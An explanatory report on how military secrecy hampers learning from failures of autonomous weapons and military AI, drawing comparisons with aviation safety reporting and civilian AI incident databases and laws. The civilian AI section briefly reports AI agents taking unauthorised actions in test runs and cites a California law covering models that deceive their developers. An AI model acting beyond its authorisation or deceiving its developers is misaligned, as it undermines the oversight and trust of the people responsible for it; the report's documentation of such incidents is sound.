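# Military secrecy and learning from the failures of autonomous systems

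## What does military secrecy cover, and how do organisations learn from failures?

Military secrecy is the set of laws, markings and habits by which armed forces keep information about their weapons, plans and operations from adversaries. The same rules keep it from the public, outside researchers and most people in government. Armed forces now apply them to autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a human approving each one. These systems sometimes fail in ways their builders did not expect, and people need to know about past failures to prevent new ones. Most of the public evidence on how secrecy affects this learning is American, as is most of the vocabulary.

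In July 2025 the US Navy held a test off California to show its best autonomous drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The public knows this because Reuters obtained videos of the crash. Weeks earlier, according to the Reuters account in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a different drone boat suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and the two makers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

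The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind, so other builders of drone boats had good reason to study it. An engineer at a rival company could see from the footage that a fast boat ran over a stationary one, but could not learn which message failed to arrive, whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one, or whether anyone has since corrected the software.

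### The systems in question

Drone boats are one of several kinds of system. Some aerial drones have a remote crew, while others navigate on their own. Air-defence batteries can have automatic modes, in which a computer engages incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Cyber agents are programs that attack or defend computer networks on their own.

Other military AI only advises. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* how the Department of Defense uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and, ultimately, possible targets. The Maven Smart System is a larger tool of the same kind. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that a March 2026 memorandum by the deputy defence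 secretary, Steve Feinberg, put it near the centre of the plan to join all the military's sensors in one network. The military is also adopting language models. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. These tools are not strictly autonomous when a human approves each action, but the same secrecy rules govern their failures.

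Misbehaviour means any action by one of these systems that its operators did not intend or authorise, whatever the cause. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

### Classification, compartments and guides

American classification rests almost wholly on presidential orders rather than statute, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception, as Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The White House's *Classified National Security Information*, the order President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top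 Secret. The official must be able to describe that damage, and must leave the information unclassified if in significant doubt. The information must also belong to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. A fault in a weapon easily fits the second of these.

According to an official briefing booklet on The Black Vault's website, people with a security clearance may see a file at their level only if they need the information for official duties (the "need to know"), and whoever holds the file must check this before handing it over. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer on a case about nuclear secrets, who gets access to those secrets but not to a counter-terrorism operation elsewhere. The rule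 works well for spies and war plans but less well for engineering, because an engineer on one drone programme has no obvious official need for the crash records of another, even if both aircraft run the same navigation software.

A special access program, a type of compartment, excludes everyone who is not on its access list, even people with Top Secret clearances. Only a handful of the most senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules will not protect it. An agency head can limit access within the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, to its director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs.

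Few people decide from scratch what is secret. A senior official with "original classification authority" decides and records the decision in a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a system and gives each one a level. Everyone else copies the marking from the guide or from an earlier document. Harper cites the last government-wide count, for 2017, of 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative (copied) ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. Agencies were using more than two thousand guides when Obama signed his order, and the Federation of American Scientists called these guides the system's "detailed operating instructions".

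The Department of Defense's manual for writing these guides, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), tells writers to ask which weak spots make a system "vulnerable to failure", how often it fails, and whether an enemy could exploit the weakness. Its checklist of facts that may warrant classification includes accuracy, miss distance, limitations, failure rates, and the plans, raw output and conclusions of tests. These are roughly the facts an accident investigator would want to publish. None is automatically secret, because the official must still weigh the damage from disclosure.

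A recent US Army inquiry shows what the military may disclose about a failure and what it may withhold. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American service members at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's investigators assigned no blame and recommended no discipline, according to ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026). Fakti.bg's *US Air Defenses Failed to Detect Iranian Drone*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that none of the sensors in use registered the drone and that the specific reasons are in a separate classified report. This was a failure to detect an attack, not misbehaviour by an autonomous system, but it shows a clear reason for secrecy, because Iran would learn from the classified explanation how to repeat the strike.

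Two details of the classification rules matter for AI. First, officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new. A report of a single stalled boat might be unclassified. Safety analysts need a table of every stall, with dates and sea conditions, but an adversary could use that table to learn when the fleet does not work. Second, under the manual, officials cannot classify an unmodified commercial item even when it becomes a critical part of a classified weapon, though the fact that the weapon contains it may be secret. The manual applies this rule to hardware. If the same logic holds for software, a flaw in a commercial AI model could be public while the list of weapons that share the flaw stayed secret.

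Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a marking below the three classification levels that keeps unclassified material from public release. Whoever writes a classification guide checks the facts that did not qualify as classified against a Pentagon registry of CUI categories. A test result can therefore be unclassified and still unavailable to outside engineers.

The Pentagon's own leaders have criticised how it classifies information. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", and he ordered a trial of AI tools to improve classification. An Air Force notice in August had already acknowledged high error rates and frequent overclassification, ExecutiveGov reports. Accident data are kept in the same files, though neither document was specifically about accidents.

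### Six steps from failure to correction

An organisation has learned from a failure when it does something differently afterwards. This depends on a series of acts by different people, divided here into six steps because secrecy could stop each one in a different way.

1. **Someone notices.** If the system's limits are secret, the people working beside it may not recognise that it has exceeded them.
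2. **Someone reports.** A witness may have no channel with the right clearance, or may fear that the report itself will disclose a secret.
3. **Someone investigates.** The specialist who understands the software may lack access to the mission logs.
4. **The investigators share the finding.** Their report takes on the markings of the facts in it and stops at the edge of the group with a need to know.
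5. **Someone fixes the fault.** A company can repair the copy it knows about and never hear that other units run the same component in a compartment.
6. **Someone checks the fix.** Without the original failure data, independent testers cannot repeat the conditions, which leaves the verdict to whoever made the repair.

All of these mechanisms could operate, but evidence is needed to show how often they do. The chain can also break without secrecy. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects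 were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a system, the chain breaks at its first link and there is no finding to classify.

A crew and its contractor can also complete nearly the whole chain inside a compartment. They can notice a fault, report it up their own line, trace it, repair it and test the repair. Secrecy most directly threatens the fourth step, sharing, because that is how people who were not there learn the lesson. So a military that is good at fixing each system might still be poor at preventing the same fault in the next one.

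### Three sources of silence

An armed force may say nothing about a failure because the law restricts disclosure. In that case the facts carry a marking, and an official who discloses them risks dismissal or loss of clearance. The silence may also come from compartments inside the organisation, which keep the facts from colleagues who have clearances and could use them. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Deeks, said that during his own time inside the government's secret world he often had no idea what was happening two feet in front of him. Or the people responsible may be reluctant to admit that something went wrong.

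Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. But a real weakness in a weapon is usually embarrassing too, so an official can give a truthful security reason for a decision that is also convenient. The order invites authorised holders of information to challenge markings they think are wrong, and promises them protection from retribution, but this procedure is only for people who already know the information.

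Companies can be reluctant to disclose failures for commercial reasons, even when the information is not classified. The American company Shield AI makes the V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically. Its propeller partly severed a US Navy official's fingers during a test, after which the company added new landing gear and warning stickers. In May 2026 a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official during training off Texas. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) found that the V-BAT had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months and that the company had dismissed several staff who raised safety concerns. Reuters also reviewed a whistleblower complaint alleging that the company obscured technical flaws to win military sales. Shield AI defends its safety record, says that mishaps are common for such drones, and attributes the second injury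 to a breach of safety procedures rather than to a defect. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating.

The three sources look alike from outside, and "no comment" on the drone boats is consistent with any of them. But a military can protect an operation and still tell other operators what broke, as the US Air Force did after an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone with a remote human crew, crashed in the Mediterranean in December 2024. It published an investigation report, which Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) describes. The report explained that the propeller had come away from the engine and recounted the crew's response, but left out the launch site and the target.

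### The double black box

AI adds a difficulty that mechanical faults, such as a broken propeller, do not. Deeks calls it the "double black box", which is also the title of her 2025 book. The outer box is the national security apparatus, which makes decisions in secret to protect intelligence and technology from adversaries, and so hides those decisions from its own public too. The inner box is the AI. A machine-learning system turns inputs into outputs through a great many numerical parameters, and no single parameter represents "this person is a combatant", so even the designers struggle to explain a given result. A congressional committee with every necessary clearance can see the secret decisions but may still be unable to find out why the AI produced the result it did.

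Interpretability researchers are trying to work out why such systems produce their outputs. Deeks welcomes the work but doubts that it will settle the matter soon. She says she is not a computer scientist, but as she understands it, making a system more explainable tends to make it less effective, and a system can give an explanation that sounds right to a person but is not the real reason for its output. Rozenshtein objected that people do this too. Deeks agreed, but replied that Congress can call a Treasury secretary back and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth.

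Her concern is democratic accountability or, as Patel's review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), puts it, how to hold the executive branch to account. Repairing faults is a narrower subject, but both boxes obstruct it. The outer box hinders reporting and sharing, while the inner one hinders investigation and repair, since an investigator with every log may still be unable to tell why a targeting aid marked the wrong vehicle. The boxes also make each other worse. One way to understand an opaque system is to let many people try it and compare what goes wrong, but secrecy limits how many can.

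Deeks argues in Just Security that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink among insiders. She presents this as a lesson of history and does not measure the effect. Her proposed remedies range from a framework statute to a larger role for allies and technology companies.

The concept fits some systems better than others. If the anonymous account of the drone boats is right, part of what went wrong was that programs failed to communicate with each other. An engineer with the logs can usually trace a fault like that, so most of the obstacle is the outer box, secrecy. A language model that gives an analyst a wrong answer on a classified network is inside both boxes, because the analyst cannot see why the model produced the answer and the company that trained it may have no right to see the question.

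## How did aviation come to share its failures, and where does military flying stand apart?

Civil airlines routinely tell each other about their mistakes, even though they are competitors with commercial reasons to keep quiet. They built this habit over decades, and a crash in 1974 did much to start it.

### TWA Flight 514

On the morning of 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was descending through cloud and turbulence towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. Air traffic control cleared the crew for their approach about 44 nautical miles out, and the captain assumed that they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation and runs its air traffic control, gives the correct minimum for that stretch as 3,400 feet. The aircraft flew into the western slope of Mount Weather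 in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. Its report, hosted by the FAA (2022), describes how the crew and the controller each thought the other was keeping the aircraft at a safe height. The crew believed a controller would not clear them for the approach until they were past all obstacles. The controller gave no altitude limit because he expected them to follow the chart. The captain had noticed the 3,400-foot figure but decided it did not apply because he was not on that part of the published route.

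About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. The pilots reported it through United's new anonymous safety-reporting programme, and the company warned its other pilots in a notice meant to prevent another "near-fatal misinterpretation" (NTSB report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*). TWA's pilots were flying the same approach, but the industry had no accepted way to get the warning to them quickly. This account comes from *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), a short history by NASA ASRS, the office that now runs the national reporting system.

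The warning went beyond United, because someone also notified the FAA. Civil and military aviation officials had been complaining for several years that pilots and controllers understood approach clearances differently, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on this as a contributing cause. The regulator therefore had information that did not reach the next crew at risk. A notice to TWA might well have prevented the accident. Another crew that queried a similar clearance received further instructions and made a radar-guided approach to Dulles instead.

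### How the reporting system works

The FAA was a poor candidate to receive reports for a national version of United's programme, because it could fine pilots or suspend their licences. It announced a confidential, non-punitive programme in May 1975, and in August it asked the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA sets the policy and handles the reports.

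Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can all send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Specialists first read each report for hazards and alert the people concerned if they find something critical. In 1996 NASA ASRS listed recent alerts that included a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747 and an ambiguous taxiway sign in Louisiana. Analysts then merge any reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and label the record so that others can search for it. The records go into a public database that goes back to 1988, as the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains. NASA also issues bulletins and newsletters and holds monthly calls with the industry, so an airline can hear about a problem without already knowing that it exists or asking for access.

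Federal rules forbid the FAA to use these reports as evidence against the people who wrote them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's circular on the programme, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may record the violation even when it imposes no penalty.

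In its first twenty years, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 338,000 reports and issued more than 2,500 alerts. NASA ASRS said that it had not exposed any reporter's identity in that time and that it had undoubtedly saved lives. The claim about lives saved is plausible but hard to measure, because there is no record of the crashes that were prevented. The reports also cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Few reports came from the armed forces. In March 1996, military personnel, cabin crew, mechanics and all remaining groups combined submitted only 33 of the 2,568 reports.

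### Investigations and compulsory reports

The main international rules for investigating crashes are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens investigates it, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. American investigators can therefore take part when a Boeing crashes abroad, with Boeing's engineers advising them, so the people who can fix a design fault learn about it. Annex 13 states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Investigators should publish the final report within twelve months if possible, a target mentioned in *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026).

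The European Union also requires reports of lesser events. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours, and their employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. National authorities enter the reports, without names, in a Union-wide database. If an employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes, but this protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

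### Do organisations learn from other people's accidents?

Aviation shares its failures on the assumption that people change what they do after reading about someone else's. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan tested a version of that assumption in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), using the accidents and incidents of American commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose earlier problems had varied causes went on to have lower accident rates than airlines whose problems all looked alike. They argue that a mixed record forces people to search harder for causes, whereas a uniform one invites an easy answer such as blaming the pilot.

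This benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. More diverse carriers seemed to learn from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. The study therefore supports learning from others, though not equally for everyone. It also suggests that an organisation that sees only its own few failures may draw too simple a lesson from them.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. They compared how well each organisation's experience of success and of failure predicted the results of later launches. The organisations learned more from failure, and that knowledge faded more slowly. If the same is true of weapons, an armed force that publicises its successful tests and withholds its failed ones is withholding the more useful information. But both studies are observational, and neither could control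 which organisations heard about a failure. A wrong answer from a targeting aid is also easier to miss than a failed orbital launch.

American air traffic control provides a more direct comparison, because four organisations that run control towers had the same published accident findings and used them differently. In the summer of 2015 two midair collisions, one between an Air Force F-16 and a small Cessna, killed seven people. The NTSB asked all four organisations to teach both cases to their controllers. The three private contractors did so. The FAA, which runs most of the busy towers, declined to include the two accidents and gave its controllers more general training. After the Washington collision in 2025, none of the tower's controllers whom investigators interviewed recognised the term for the safety method that the FAA said it had been teaching.

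### State aircraft and the two inquiries

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention limits the treaty to civil aircraft. It excludes "state aircraft", meaning those that military, customs and police services use, including military drones. Governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. When a military aircraft crashes, the armed force that flew it therefore has no duty under Annex 13 to let in another country's investigators or publish what it finds.

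Many armed forces still investigate thoroughly. The US Air Force usually holds two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board goes first and tries to prevent the accident from happening again. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military may not use what they say under that promise to punish them. This protection, called the safety privilege, also covers the board's deliberations and recommendations. A separate accident board then collects evidence for public release and any legal proceedings. It receives factual material from the first inquiry, such as photographs and flight data, but must interview witnesses again without promising confidentiality. The published report on the MQ-9 Reaper that lost its propeller over the Mediterranean came from an accident board.

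The case for the privilege is that a mechanic who skipped an inspection will admit it only if the admission cannot end his career. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), a pilot injured while ejecting was suing the makers of his escape equipment, and the companies wanted the confidential statements from the safety inquiry. The Air Force argued that witnesses would speak less freely if such statements became public, and the Supreme Court let it withhold them. That ground differs from the one in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which concerned military secrets. Privileged material need not be classified, and military safety offices can share it, including across services that fly the same aircraft, such as the V-22 Osprey.

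Civil aviation accepts much of the same reasoning. Annex 13 restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, and NASA removes names. The larger difference is that civil investigations normally publish their recommendations along with their analysis. The Air Force's public report explains the cause but ordinarily leaves recommendations to the privileged report. An outside engineer may therefore learn why an aircraft crashed but not what the Air Force decided to change, and so cannot judge whether the change would work. Protecting witnesses does not obviously require withholding recommendations. Britain's Ministry of Defence publishes them in redacted inquiry reports, including several on crashes of its Watchkeeper drone.

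### The collision at Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Because an airliner was involved, the NTSB led the investigation and published its findings in full. The findings give outsiders an unusually detailed view of how the Army collects and uses safety information.

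The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river with a maximum height of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height along the eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33, and even closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Controllers relied on "visual separation", in which a pilot says he can see the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor twice said he had the jet in sight, but he had probably picked out the wrong lights among several aircraft approaching in the dark. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, although each of its errors was within tolerance.

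There had been plenty of warning. The NTSB pulled together records from several separate systems, some of which overlap:

| Record | What it held about helicopters and airliners near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data | 15,214 close encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | The FAA and its data-sharing programme |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the data-sharing programme |
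| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 90 close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA and the data-sharing programme |
| NASA's ASRS | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| The Army's near-miss system | None | The Army |

The largest number counts every time a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically. It may include encounters in which a pilot was watching the other aircraft and keeping clear, which radar cannot show. In 85 of these encounters the gap was less than 1,500 feet sideways and less than 200 feet vertically, and those are much harder to call routine. Another measure, on which the airport did not stand out, missed the height at which the two aircraft met. It counts how often cockpit systems order pilots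 to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, which happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights there, against 21.7 nationally. The systems do not give those orders below 900 feet during a descent.

The FAA had most of the evidence and did little with it. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet had a near miss in the area of the later collision. Controllers then formed a group that proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, but their managers did not act. The group also asked to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, and the FAA refused because, it said, the term applied to movement on the ground. Between 2022 and 2025, FAA software flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision.

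The Army knew much less. It did not belong to the FAA's data-sharing programme, which had more than 250 members in 2024, including 45 airlines. It neither asked the FAA for data nor routinely used what the FAA published. Pentagon policy required the Army to analyse flight recordings for safety, but an Army official testified that the requirement had no funding, so the Army studied Black Hawk data only for maintenance. If it had looked further, it would probably have noticed that helicopters often flew too high. Of 523 helicopter flights through the relevant part of Route 4 in the thirteen months up to the collision, 260 exceeded the height limit at least once.

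Fear of punishment does not seem to explain why the Army's pilots did not report hazards. Investigators found a generally non-punitive atmosphere in the helicopter unit, and crews said they were comfortable raising concerns, yet they had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. The NTSB could not establish why and recommended a survey to find out. FAA staff did file reports, although some feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired. This complicates the argument for safety privilege, because protecting people who speak up achieves little if reporting is not part of their ordinary work.

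When a helicopter without the right equipment triggers a collision warning in an airliner, only the airliner's crew receives it. The NTSB found that helicopter operators were largely unaware of their part in these near misses, and that one of them changed its procedures after learning of it. An Army representative said at the board's hearing that such information would be valuable.

### Broadcasting a position

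Secrecy more directly affected what the helicopter transmitted. Most aircraft near a large airport must use ADS-B Out, a system that continuously broadcasts their position to controllers and other aircraft. Federal rules exempt the armed forces on sensitive government missions. The Pentagon considered this training flight sensitive because of its routes and landing sites, so the crew did not have to broadcast.

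The crew appear to have tried to turn the broadcast on anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, they switched the transponder to the mode that should have started it, although Army procedures didn't allow crews to change modes in flight. The helicopter still didn't broadcast, because someone had installed the transponder with the wrong settings. The Army had no regular inspection that would have caught this, and investigators found incorrect settings on several other helicopters. Other types of military aircraft use the same model of transponder, so they may have the same fault.

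The missing ADS-B broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because controllers could already see the helicopter on radar and the airliner had no equipment for receiving ADS-B signals. The evidence therefore does not show that military secrecy killed the airline passengers. But the NTSB concluded that the Army's procedures made its aircraft less visible to modern collision-avoidance equipment, even on flights that did not need secrecy. It recommended that the armed services let crews turn the broadcast on in flight, and that the Pentagon maximize its use in crowded airspace.

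### What the board wanted to change

The NTSB named the lack of effective data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor, and several of its 50 recommendations address this problem. It asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, keep a public database of such encounters, and tell everyone involved in a near miss while the records still exist. It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters in American airspace and to give flight safety its own staff and money. It also called for an audit of whether the FAA's control towers share safety data with outside operators.

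The civil system also restricts access to safety data. Airlines give their data to the sharing programme on condition that it stays confidential, and under a 2012 agreement the NTSB may request it only in connection with specific airline accidents. The board needs approval for each request and may not publish what it receives without the programme's review. It saw many of the pilots' reports about Washington only as anonymous summaries. Without such terms, airlines might well stop contributing. The military makes a similar argument for privilege. But participating airlines can see what the combined data show, and the Army had stayed out of the programme.

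Publishing a recommendation does not oblige anyone to follow it. The NTSB's chairwoman said at its final meeting on the collision that the board had called 17 times since 2006 for equipment that receives ADS-B signals, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The article puts the cost of the equipment at roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per aircraft. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA had told the NTSB that it would not extend its ADS-B requirements. Homendy (2026) was still pressing for action that July in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*.

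The public database would be awkward for the Pentagon. Military aircraft made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the thirteen months the FAA analysed, so many of the entries would probably concern them. Since the Pentagon treats some of those flights as sensitive, someone will have to decide how much of each encounter the public may see.

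## How are failures of civilian AI reported, and why are military systems left out?

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections of AI failures, was inspired by aviation. Its founders hoped that companies would read about each other's mistakes and avoid repeating them. Aviation investigators can collect wreckage and question crews, but nobody has comparable powers over most AI failures, so volunteers and researchers have had to work from public information. More recently, legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. Both the databases and the laws mostly leave out military systems, for different reasons.

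### Databases built from public reports

Anyone can send a news story to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review it and group it with other stories about the same event. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. A few contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one.

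News stories can show that something went wrong but rarely explain why. The editors have tried to fill this gap by recording responses from the companies involved, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents. They conclude that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for teaching engineers to prevent them. They also describe an exception, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. A researcher could identify 24 detailed sources of risk because the authorities had investigated the crash and published their reports.

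An AI agent is a program, usually controlled by a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code. To find out why an agent misbehaved, an investigator needs its activity logs, its instructions and any reasoning it wrote out. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that voluntary databases usually lack this material because it may be sensitive.

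The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about the same event. It covers both incidents, which the OECD defines as leading to actual harm, such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident.

A newer collection covers only failures with features specific to agents and requires more evidence. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 types of source, including court records and security advisories, and found 602 candidate incidents. Merging duplicates left 487 records. For each record, they had to retrieve a source and copy an exact quotation that showed the event had happened. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve the evidence.

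These collections do not measure failure rates. Of the 336 registry records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved real harm, but this is not the share of agents, or even of agent failures, that cause harm. The registry includes many weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone suffered, so the percentage falls when researchers demonstrate more of them. It rose to 40 per cent when Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most.

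The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Real harm occurred in 54 per cent of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those for systems that ask a person to approve their actions. This gap is weak evidence that armed forces should give machines less freedom, because the approval group contained only two records of real attacks or spontaneous failures, against 33 in the autonomous group, and nobody knows how many systems of either kind were in use.

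To calculate a failure rate, someone must also count the times when nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this in July 2026. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*. This figure applies only to the test, because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and left off some of the developers' usual safeguards.

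Military failures can enter these collections if the evidence is public. The collision between the US Navy's drone boats could qualify, because Reuters obtained the videos. A failure in a classified test produces no public evidence for volunteers to submit or curators to quote. A small number of military entries is therefore not evidence that military systems rarely fail.

### Reports that the law requires

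Four sets of rules place the duty to report on the developer instead of waiting for evidence to reach the press.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after the company learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
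| EU code for general-purpose models | One of the most powerful models is involved in similar harm or in a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
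| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

As of December 2026, much of this is not yet happening in practice. Article 73 has applied since 2 August (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026), but it covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for those. Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is unclear how many reports Article 73 can produce before then. Systems already in service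 on those dates will come under the law only if their design later changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

The duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, were not delayed. Developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents, and they can sign the code to show that they comply. The AI Office can demand information and carry out inspections.

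SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, they must report incidents and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The law exempts individual reports from public-records requests, so the public will learn little from them, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act has a similar aim. Illinois went further in 2026, becoming the first state to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

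Every deadline in the table is counted from when the company learns of an incident or concludes that one has happened. A company that monitors its systems poorly can therefore take months to notice a failure and still report it on time.

### Why the laws leave out armed forces

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" means that the Act still covers systems with both military and civilian purposes. If an army's image-analysis software later goes to the police, the Act covers the police version.

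The legislators gave their reasons in recital 24, part of the Act's preamble. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. For defence, the legislators called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework", particularly where AI is involved in lethal force. They also mentioned the operational needs of national security work, but most of their argument is about who has the authority to regulate. They did not claim that a confidential report on a faulty military system would be dangerous.

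International law has no equivalent of Article 73. It limits how states fight, and many states have accepted a treaty duty to check that new weapons are lawful, but it does not generally require a government to tell its allies, or other users of the same software, that a targeting aid has malfunctioned. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

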